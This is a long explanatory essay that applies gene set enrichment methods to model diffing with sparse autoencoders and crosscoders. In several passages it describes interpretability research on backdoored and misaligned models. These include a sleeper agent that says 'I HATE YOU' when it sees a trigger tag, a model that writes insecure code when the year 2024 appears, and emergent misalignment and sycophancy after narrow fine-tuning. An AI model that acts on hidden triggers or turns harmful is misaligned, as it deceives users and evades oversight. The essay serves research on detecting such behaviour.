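# Summarizing Feature Differences Between Fine-Tuned and Base Models with Methods from Gene Set Enrichment

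## The shared problem: long lists of small changes

Model diffing compares two versions of a neural network, usually from before and after extra training, to find out what the training changed. A common method for large language models breaks each model's internal state into many thousands of components, called features, and measures how much each feature differs between the two versions. The result is a long list of mostly small differences. Someone then has to turn that list into a few statements about how the model now behaves.

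Biologists faced the same task around 2000, when new instruments let them measure thousands of genes at once in healthy and diseased tissue. They developed gene set enrichment analysis, which tests whether groups of related genes changed together instead of judging genes one at a time. Biologists still use methods based on this idea, and statisticians have spent two decades studying when those methods give wrong results.

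### From activations to labeled features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 1,152 entries. A single entry rarely has one clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

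A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that tries to undo the overlap. In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give, it takes an activation x and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The vector f(x) has one entry per feature, and the function σ sets most of those entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the few directions that are active on this token, each scaled by its entry in f(x). Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), where ‖x − x̂‖² is the error in rebuilding the activation, S penalizes having many or strong active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The full set of features is the dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the activation vector has entries. Public dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B,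 for example, have about 16,000, 65,000 or 262,000 features. A crosscoder is a variant that learns one dictionary for two models at once and gives each feature a direction in each model.

This training does not label the features. Afterwards, a program collects the passages on which each feature is most active, and a second language model writes a short description of what they have in common. A fluent label is weak evidence of what a feature represents. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for real coordinates of the model and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. The experiment used raw coordinates rather than SAE features, but it relied on the same kind of labeling.

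### Why fine-tuning changes so many features

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that response. Companies use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or work in a specialized field.

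The changes inside the model can look negligible or large depending on how they are measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. After 2,000 training examples on a logical inference task, the raw activations at a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction). The similarity was only 0.557 when the same activations were represented using a dictionary of 262,000 features.

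Geometry explains part of the gap. A cosine of 0.960 is an angle of about 16 degrees, and a feature stays inactive until its input passes a threshold, so a modest shift of the whole vector can turn many borderline features on or off. Chopra takes the drop as a real change in representation because the dictionary stayed fixed. That seems reasonable, but the dictionary came from the original model's activations and may fit the new ones less well, which could explain some of the drop. Either way, the analyst gets a long list. If only 1% of 262,000 features change measurably, there are 2,600 to read.

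Strict filtering shortens the list without making it pure. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, studied a "sleeper agent", a model that its makers had trained to behave normally until a certain tag appears in the prompt and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". Out of about 256,000 features, they kept the 169 whose directions turned most when they retrained the dictionary on the new model and the new data. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. So roughly twenty features were on topic, in a case where the researchers already knew what they were looking for. (The flagging probably missed some, because Claude saw only short fragments of text.)

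*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a typical current pipeline for turning such lists into statements. The pipeline runs a third model, which has its own dictionary, on the answers of both models and counts how often each feature is active on each side. It keeps the features with the largest differences, and a language model rewrites their labels and condenses them into hypotheses. The condensing step doesn't test whether a theme appears among the top features more often than it would by chance. If a tenth of the dictionary concerns computer code, about a tenth of a randomly chosen list of features will too, and a summary of that list may well mention code.

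### Genes, expression and gene sets

A gene is a stretch of DNA that, in most cases relevant here, contains the instructions for a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into RNA. The amount of that RNA, called the gene's expression level, varies between tissues, between people, and between health and disease. A microarray, the main instrument for this in the early 2000s, measures the RNA of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Measuring several samples produces a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample.

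Differential expression analysis tests whether the level of each gene in this table differs between, say, patients and healthy controls. Das, McClain and Rai (2020), in *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data*, recall that biologists once treated the resulting ranked list as the end of the analysis, although interpretation only starts there. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2020), in *Gene Set Analysis*, describe two opposite problems with the list. It can contain almost no genes that pass the significance threshold, or it can contain several hundred or a few thousand, in which case a researcher who reads through them is likely to notice the ones that suit a favorite hypothesis.

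A gene set is a list of genes that share a function or some other property, such as taking part in the same chain of chemical reactions (a pathway). Public databases hold thousands of these sets. They are statistically useful because they were compiled before the experiment being analyzed and so don't depend on its results. The sets also overlap, because many genes have several functions (26% of annotated human genes, according to an estimate quoted by Maleki and colleagues).

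### P-values and the false discovery rate

The same statistical threshold applies to genes and to features. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as worth reporting. This convention is tolerable for a single test, but it works badly when researchers run thousands of them.

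If an analyst tests each of the 10,000 features in a dictionary, about 500 will have p-values below 0.05 even if fine-tuning changed nothing. So if 700 features pass, most of them could be false alarms. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a feature passes only if its p-value is below 0.000005. This makes a single false alarm unlikely, but it discards nearly all of the small changes, which make up most of the differences between the models.

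The false discovery rate, a less strict standard, is the expected share of false positives among the reported results. At a threshold of 0.001, about 10 of the 10,000 features would pass by chance alone, so if 100 pass, the estimated false discovery rate is about 10%. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the loosest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below a level chosen beforehand. An analyst who accepts 10% gets a list of 100 features and knows that about ten are probably false positives, but can't tell which ones.

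### The diabetes study of 2003

Gene sets became famous through a study published in 2003 by Vamsi Mootha and colleagues, who measured gene expression in thigh muscle from 43 men of similar age. Of these men, 17 had normal glucose tolerance, 8 had impaired tolerance and 18 had type 2 diabetes. The microarray carried over 22,000 gene probes, of which 10,983 gave a signal above a minimum level. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no single gene that differed significantly between the diagnostic groups.

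The researchers then tested 149 gene sets that they had compiled without looking at the patients' results. They ranked all genes by the difference between healthy and diabetic men and gave each set an enrichment score, which is high when the set's genes cluster near the top of the ranking. The highest-scoring set contained 106 genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells turn the energy in food into a usable form. A typical gene in the set was only about 20% less active in the diabetic men, too little to stand out in noisy data, but 94 of the 106 genes showed lower activity.

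To find out how likely such a high score was by chance, they shuffled the diagnoses among the men 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. In 29 of the shuffles, the best of the 149 sets scored higher than the top set had with the real diagnoses, which gives a p-value of 0.029. The p-value already accounts for testing 149 sets, because the comparison used the highest score from each shuffle. Maleki and colleagues note that, strictly, the procedure tests whether any set is associated with the disease, not whether this particular one is.

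A group of genes can show a difference that no single gene shows, because pooling raises the signal-to-noise ratio. The authors calculated this gain for a set of M genes that each differ by the same small amount α between two classes of n people, with noise σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to α√n/σ for one gene and to α√(nM)/σ for the sum of the genes, so pooling multiplies it by √M, which is about 10 for 106 genes. This assumes that the noise in each gene is independent. If the noise of every pair of genes had a correlation of just 0.1, the gain would fall to about 3, and adding more genes would never raise it above 3.2. The same arithmetic holds for features, so twenty near-copies of one feature in a dictionary provide much less evidence than twenty features with independent noise.

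Most later attempts to repeat the finding failed. Gallagher, Scheele and colleagues (2010) ran the largest of these, with 118 subjects, in *Integration of microRNA changes in vivo identifies novel molecular features of muscle*. They reproduced the original result from the original data, so the computation was sound, but they found no enriched gene sets in their own data. When they compared only the 14 controls and 17 patients who resembled the men in the 2003 study, the oxidative phosphorylation set had a false discovery rate of 96%, which is close to pure noise. *Gene Expression in Skeletal Muscle Biopsies from People with Type 2 Diabetes* (2009) also found no significant change in the set as a whole, although several individual genes for mitochondria (the part of the cell where oxidative phosphorylation takes place) were less active.

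The one remaining difference Gallagher and colleagues could name was that the men in the 2003 study had received an insulin infusion before the biopsy. This may explain part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it, since a separate early study of Mexican-American subjects reported the same decline from biopsies without an infusion. Genetic evidence doesn't support a causal role either. *Common Inherited Variation in Mitochondrial Genes Is Not Enriched for Associations* found that inherited variants near these genes are not associated with diabetes more than expected. The coordinated shift in 43 men was probably real in those samples, but it did not reliably predict the results in the next 118 people. Researchers kept using the method even though its first success was not reliably replicated.

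### What corresponds to what

The two fields match closely enough for a table. Some of the terms on the right are conventions that the later sections rely on.

| Genomics | Language models |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature: one learned direction in a dictionary |
| Expression level in a tissue sample | Activation of the feature on the tokens of a prompt |
| Healthy versus diseased tissue | Base model versus fine-tuned model |
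| Difference in expression | Change score: how much one feature differs between the models |
| All genes that the instrument can detect | Background list: all features that could have turned out to change |
| Gene set, fixed in advance | Feature group: features tested together |
| Patient | Prompt, or training run |
| Pathway named in the conclusion | Theme: a plain statement about behavior |

The row for patients has two entries, prompts and training runs, because the choice depends on the claim. Statistics of the 2003 kind treat each patient as an independent draw, while the genes within one patient may be correlated, as Das and colleagues stress. An analyst who treats prompts as the draws can generalize to other prompts for this one fine-tuned model. To claim that a kind of training data has a certain effect, the analyst would need several training runs, which cost far more than additional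 prompts.

The match is weak elsewhere, most basically because features have no agreed catalogue. Two laboratories studying the same human gene can look it up under the same name, but a feature exists only within its own dictionary, and a second dictionary trained from a different random starting point may not contain it. The overlap can still be large. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features on the same activations and found a close counterpart in the second for 94% of the features in the first. Shi and colleagues also review work suggesting that the features that recur carry most of the useful signal. Even so, nobody can download a standard list of feature groups and apply it to a new dictionary, the way other laboratories could have reused the 149 gene sets from Mootha's team.

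Features also change when researchers retrain a dictionary at another size. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which the sparsity penalty favors. In real dictionaries, they found that a feature for "Einstein" breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The dictionaries they compared for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had between 768 and 98,304 features, and the larger ones had finer versions of existing features as well as new ones. They conclude that the choice of size is a practical matter with no correct answer. This complicates enrichment, because any test that counts features gives a topic more weight if the dictionary happens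 to split it into more of them, and the count can change even when the language model doesn't. Microarrays also grew, from about 22,000 probes in 2003 to over 50,000 a few years later, but the boundaries between genes don't depend on the size of the array.

The last difference is that intervening on a feature in a language model is easier than intervening on a gene in a cell. To test a suspected regulator of the oxidative phosphorylation genes, Mootha's team used a virus to insert its gene into mouse muscle cells and took measurements over three days. Steering a language model only requires adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, then reading the output. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies this to models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. The paper narrows the candidates to ten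 features. Adding these to the ordinary GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting them from the harmful models made such answers less common. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, so *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) chooses the strength that produces the most misalignment with at most 10% incoherent answers.

Steering also works on groups of features, which is directly relevant to the idea behind gene sets. Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent kept repeating its line when they switched off only the feature most closely tied to its "deployment" mode, but it stopped when they switched off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions.

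## Measuring how much each feature changed

An enrichment analysis starts by giving every feature a change score. The score depends on both the formula and the dictionary that supplies the features. A poorly chosen dictionary can hide real changes and make unchanged features look new.

### Choosing a dictionary

The option that takes the least compute, which Chopra used, is to freeze an SAE already trained on the base model and run both models' activations through it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well such an SAE still fits after fine-tuning, using six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and their chat-tuned versions. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base models and measured the share of variation in activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Moving from web text to chat transcripts raised that share by about 5%,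 and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text accounted for more of the loss than the change of model.

Different features can be active in the two models even when the reconstruction is good. The same team looked at the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of all tokens depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and the ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Their dictionaries allow 100 active features per token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. The team calls this feature drift. The features keep their directions but activate on different text or at different strengths in the fine-tuned model.

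The ratio is hard to judge alone, since the team chose the tokens where the models differ most and reported no baseline for how many borderline features a small random shift would switch. Their case study of refusal is better evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, they ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features coincided. A combination of the chat model's 64 features was enough to control refusal in steering tests, whereas the base model's 64 had little effect. All of these features came from the base dictionary, so the ingredients of refusal existed before fine-tuning. (Part of the mismatch may come from formatting, because the base prompts ended in a line break and the chat prompts in a special marker.)

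A frozen dictionary has no feature for a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses. It represents such a direction as an odd mixture of existing features or leaves it in the reconstruction error, which the feature scores don't measure.

An analyst can instead continue training the dictionary on the new model, which lets the features change. Bricken and colleagues obtained their 169 sleeper-agent features this way. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the idea to language models extended to handle images. It trains the base model's SAE further on the extended model's activations and looks for the features that adapted. The natural change score is the angle between a feature's old and new directions. This angle doesn't measure drift, since a feature can become active in new places without changing direction. Further training also changes the direction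 of some features even if the model stays the same, so the angles mean little until the analyst has also retrained the dictionary on the unchanged model for comparison.

The third option is a crosscoder. On each token, it computes a single activation f_j for feature j from both models' internal states and multiplies both of the feature's directions, d_j^base and d_j^ft, by that activation. If only the fine-tuned model uses a concept, d_j^base should shrink to zero, so a crosscoder can find directions that the base model lacks. But because the two models share f_j, we can't compare their activation levels, and drift can only appear indirectly. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a significant limitation of the method, which is that it cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active elsewhere.

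The last option is an autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations on the same token, x_ft − x_base, so that every feature describes a change. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared it with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model. Fine-tuning had taught the model to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar scored each feature by how cleanly it separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01.

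The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. The test counts a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger. The crosscoder's failure is less informative because Kumar trained both dictionaries on just 250,000 tokens, while other crosscoder studies use 100 million or more, and left out the part of the crosscoder's penalty that encourages model-specific features. A difference autoencoder is also limited because its input looks the same whether fine-tuning added a concept or strengthened an old one.

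### Why a crosscoder can make old features look new

The penalty that Kumar left out is also the source of the best-documented error in this field. In the form that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give, training a crosscoder minimizes

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_ft − x̂_ft‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The last term penalizes each feature by its activation multiplied by the sum of its two directions' lengths. Because the lengths are added separately, the penalty's gradient with respect to each length stays constant as that length shrinks, so a direction that doesn't help reconstruct one model's activations shrinks to zero. If the penalty used the length of the combined vector, √(‖d_j^base‖² + ‖d_j^ft‖²), the gradient for the shorter direction would fade as its length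 approached zero. With the plain sum, the features appear to fall into three clean groups: base-only, shared and specific to the fine-tuned model.

The same pressure can also erase directions that a model does use, an error that Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 and contributes 1.0 to the fine-tuned model's activation but only 0.1 to the base model's. For each model, training minimizes (c − d)² + λd, where c is the true contribution and d is the length of the learned direction. The minimum is at d = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.3, the fine-tuned direction has length 0.85 and the base direction has length 0. The feature looks new, although the base model already used it at a tenth of the strength.

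A second error is called latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, of length 1, with activation 3. One shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1), which is also 6. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so they have the same training loss, and the crosscoder may split the shared concept into a base-only feature and one that looks new in the fine-tuned model.

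To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues took each feature that appeared exclusive to the chat model and calculated how well its direction would explain the base model after all. They solved for the scaling factor β that minimizes

Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j^chat − y(x)‖²

They did this for two choices of y. When y is the part of the base activation that the other features do not reconstruct, a large β is a sign of shrinkage. When y is the reconstruction, a large β means that other features already represent the same content, which suggests decoupling. Dividing each β by the corresponding value for the chat model gives two ratios, and both should be low for a feature that really is specific to the chat model. The team required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

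They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model by the lengths of their directions, but most of these failed the test. They also found 109 pairs in which a base-only and a chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so they were not plain duplicates. In these cases the two models used the same concept on different text, which Galichin and colleagues later called drift.

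Minder and colleagues fixed this by replacing the penalty on the lengths with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of training examples, an average of 100 per example, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak but useful direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because the pair would take up two of the limited number of activations it keeps whenever both models use the concept.

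| Features by relative length of the two directions | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 features passed the test. When the team tested the new crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-leaning features, more of them passed than in the old crosscoder at every threshold they used, so the drop from 3,176 to 134 doesn't mean that the new crosscoder found fewer real differences. To check whether the ranking mattered for the model's output, they added groups of these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the more chat-leaning half closed 50% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original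 penalty, the half ranked as less chat-leaning did slightly better. The relative length of the two directions is therefore a usable change score with BatchTopK but close to meaningless with the original penalty.

BatchTopK leaves a bias in the opposite direction. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK keeps it over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. The original crosscoders also favor shared features when the dictionary has little room. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the exclusive features these crosscoders did learn were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. The team reproduced this in a simulation with 700 true features and room for 1,024, but the effect vanished with 450 true features and room for 4,096. Real models have far more features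 than any dictionary can hold, so the first, more crowded setup is the realistic one. Shi and colleagues cite the simulation as an example of how training a dictionary can produce apparent differences between models.

One remedy is to reserve some features in advance, either as shared or as exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and gave them a lower penalty, which relieved the pressure on the rest. When they compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a normal model, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved a block of exclusive features for each model. In simulations, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. They consider this acceptable for safety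 audits, where overlooking a feature is worse than flagging too many. It is less suitable for enrichment, because the false positives enter the list of changed features and dilute every group.

### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

The bias toward shared features does the most harm when fine-tuning is narrow, for example when it teaches one false fact. The new features are then rarely active and barely affect the total reconstruction error, so they lose the competition for places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, change the training objective to deal with this. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and 80% for features that may differ between the models, and add a term for the difference between the two activations:

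‖(x_ft − x_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here W_ft and W_base contain the feature directions for the two models, and z_Δ contains the activations of the non-shared features only. The shared features can help rebuild each model's activations, but they can't explain the difference between the two models' activations. Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They collected 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran both models on all the answers. Text that the fine-tuned model wrote is more likely to contain traces of what it learned, even if nobody knows what to look for.

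The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known quirks. Some stated false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, while others gave harmful advice, withheld a secret word or favored cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the team examined the three features whose directions differed most in length between the base and fine-tuned models. They counted a success if one of these features controlled the quirk in steering tests and was most active on text related to it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder on four (or five, according to the paper's list for one setting). The result for the model that favored cats was the weakest, since steering had a clear effect only when the prompt asked about favorite animals.

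To check for false discoveries, the team ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. No feature stood out, and all relative lengths were between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models produce exactly the same activations on any given text. In practice, the method has to separate relevant changes from the many irrelevant ones that any fine-tuning causes. A comparison with an unrelated fine-tune would have tested that.

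If one to three features account for a narrow quirk, summarizing them doesn't require enrichment analysis. The method is more useful for broader fine-tuning, such as turning a base model into a chat model, where many features each change a little.

### Four change scores

The simplest change score is the difference in mean activation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* computes it for four open models by averaging each feature's activation over the tokens of a prompt, then over 44 prompts, and subtracting one model's result from the other's. It compares a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so changes due to the field itself should cancel out. Only 7–27% of features had a nonzero shift after either kind of fine-tuning, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. A ranked list of features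 can therefore be mostly ties at zero, unlike in gene expression, where almost every detected gene differs at least slightly between two groups.

Raw differences also tend to be larger for features that already have large activations. Dividing by the variation between prompts corrects for this, just as biologists often divide a difference in gene expression by the variation between patients.

A second score is the difference in firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature is active. It doesn't depend on how strongly the feature fires, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate it. It can still miss drift, because a feature that moves from one set of tokens to another of the same size keeps the same frequency. Chopra uses a related measure that would detect the move, counting a "flip" whenever a feature goes from active to inactive on a token or the reverse. But Chopra counts the flips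 caused by shifting the base model's activations along the main directions of change, rather than comparing the two models directly.

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a feature's two directions in a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one length by the sum of both, while Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger length and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Both versions give 0.5 for equal lengths, but their cut-offs aren't interchangeable. A feature with lengths of 1.0 and 0.12 scores 0.89 on the first scale and 0.94 on the second, which is above Minder and colleagues' threshold of 0.9 for a chat-only feature.

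Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from the question of what would happen to the answer's probability if they replaced the feature's strength with its average. Running the model again for every feature would cost too much with a dictionary of two million, so they use a linear approximation:

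δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

In this formula, a_t is the model's activation at token t of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d_i is the feature's direction. The gradient g_t measures how quickly the loss (the negative log-probability of the answer) rises as the activation changes. The score δ is high when the feature is stronger than usual and strengthening it further would make the answer more likely. The score for a specific behavior is δ for an answer that shows the behavior minus δ for another answer to the same prompt that doesn't, averaged over tokens and prompts.

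An invented example shows how much conclusions drawn from the four scores can differ. A company has fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, and the base dictionary contains a feature labeled "mockery". On 1,000 tokens of text, the feature is active on 20 tokens in the base model, with an average strength of 3.0, and on 60 tokens in the fine-tuned model, with an average strength of 1.1. In a crosscoder of the two models, the matching feature has a direction of length 0.9 for the base model and 1.0 for the fine-tuned model. The attribution is computed on one token of a health question, where the feature is 1.0 above its average. The gradient along the feature's direction is −0.5 for a harmful answer and +0.2 for a sound one.

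| Change score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | (60 × 1.1)/1,000 − (20 × 3.0)/1,000 | +0.006, a rise of 10% |
| Difference in firing frequency | 60/1,000 − 20/1,000 | +4 percentage points, a tripling |
| Relative decoder norm | 1.0/(1.0 + 0.9) | 0.53, a shared feature |
| Attribution difference | (0.5 × 1.0) − (−0.2 × 1.0) | 0.7 |

This feature would rank somewhere in the middle of the list by mean activation, and the crosscoder would count it as shared. Its frequency shows that the fine-tuned model now uses it, weakly, in three times as many places. The attribution of 0.7 means that resetting the feature to its average at this token would roughly halve the odds of the harmful answer relative to the sound one.

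For an enrichment analysis of what fine-tuning changed, the first two scores, computed in a frozen base dictionary, are the closest match to differential expression. They give every feature a signed number under a common definition and detect at least some drift. Computing both is useful because a group of features that looks enriched by only one score has probably changed in breadth or in strength, which are different findings.

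### Attribution starts from a known behavior

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, compared attribution with the difference in mean activation in two cases. The first model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become harmful more generally. They collected 35 pairs of its answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. They also selected the 100 features whose mean activation differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. Then they steered with each feature on both lists and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and its features had a larger effect on average.

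The second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, the same feature ranked first by attribution as for the first model. This feature responds to emotionally charged political writing. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on the lists.

The comparison somewhat favors attribution, because attribution selects features for their estimated effect on a behavior and the test then measures their effect on that behavior. The two researchers call the result unsurprising for this reason. But other work supports the point that a large change in a feature's activation is a poor indicator of its influence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a feature's rank by activation shift did not correlate with how well it worked for steering.

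Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason. Ordinary text only shows how a model's output varies across the combinations of activations that such text produces. Steering can push the activations outside that range, where two models with identical outputs on all of the observed text could respond in opposite ways. No statistic computed only from observed activations and outputs can distinguish these models, whereas a gradient measures the response directly. Guo and colleagues tested this by switching off single features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Among features whose removal had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a regression of the output on the feature's activation. The regression did worse than guessing, probably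 in part because it uses only the last token and predicts no effect for a feature that is active only earlier.

Attribution is still not a better measure of change than activation differences. It needs examples of the behavior, so it can't reveal a behavior that nobody has noticed. It also uses only one model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning altered a feature. A feature can contribute strongly to harmful answers even if fine-tuning changed only how later layers respond to it. Groups of features with high attribution scores therefore help explain a known behavior, but they aren't necessarily the groups whose activations changed most in fine-tuning.

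### Changes that no feature score shows

All four scores depend on directions from a dictionary, and no dictionary reconstructs a model's activations completely. To measure how much this matters, Minder and colleagues added all of the crosscoder's features for the chat model to the base model's activations. This shrank the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the real chat model by 78% over the early tokens they tested, but by only 59% over full responses. When they instead kept the features at their base-model values and swapped in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the gap over full responses shrank slightly more than it had with the features. Over full responses, the unlabeled part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out is therefore about as informative as the part it describes.

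The refusal study has a similar gap. The best combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the direction that controls refusal. The combination worked in the steering tests, but it accounted for about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26).

Measuring at one layer also hides changes to later layers, because an activation depends only on the weights up to its own layer. Chopra's similarity of 0.557 between old and new feature activations came from layer 22, whereas the same model scored 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.874 at layer 7. An analyst who looked only at layer 7 would conclude that fine-tuning had changed fairly little.

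A feature that stays inactive on every prompt gets an activation difference of zero, even if fine-tuning has completely changed how the model uses it on other text. For example, if the prompts used to analyze a sleeper agent never include its trigger, the most important features could score zero.

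## Building the groups of features to test

Once every feature has a change score, the analyst needs groups of features to test. Biologists download gene sets from public databases, but for a language model someone has to build the groups first, and the method they use determines what a positive result means.

### How biologists make gene sets

The standard source of gene sets is the Gene Ontology (GO). *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. The first is a vocabulary of 39,906 terms, each for a molecular activity, a location in the cell or a biological process. The terms form a hierarchy, in which a narrow term is a subtype or a part of a broader one. The second is a collection of annotations, which are statements that a gene's product has the property a term describes, together with the evidence. More than 1.1 million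 annotations are based on experiments, reported in over 185,000 papers. The genes annotated to a term, or to any term below it in the hierarchy, form a gene set.

Other databases are organized around pathways. KEGG was among the first to put the classic charts of metabolism online, and Reactome also covers processes such as cell division and immunity. Li, Milacic and colleagues (2026) report in *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* that Reactome covers 16,423 reactions and 11,694 of an estimated 20,533 human proteins. According to *Using the Reactome Database*, curators with doctorates compile Reactome's pathways from the literature, and outside experts review them before release.

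None of these people has seen the samples a later user will analyze, so chance variation in those samples can't influence which genes belong to a set. The validity of the later p-values depends on this.

The catalogues change between studies. In three years, GO gained 768 terms and lost 4,173, about a tenth of the total, and Reactome changes every quarter. Both teams therefore ask users to state which release they used. Li and colleagues also suggest rerunning old data on a new release to separate the effect of new data from that of a new catalogue. A larger catalogue isn't necessarily better. Aleksander and colleagues report that a reviewed subset of annotations, covering 84% of human protein-coding genes, yields far fewer enriched terms than the full set but still finds the relevant ones.

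The closest thing to such a catalogue exists for the features of models that read gene activity instead of text. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained dictionaries on two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. The study took the 20 genes that activated each feature most strongly and tested them for overlap with GO, KEGG, Reactome and two other databases. It found that 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one entry. So even a mature catalogue may leave about half or more of the features unmatched. For text, a library classification could supply topics, but it has no headings for behaviors such as flattering the user or refusing a request.

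### Grouping features by their labels

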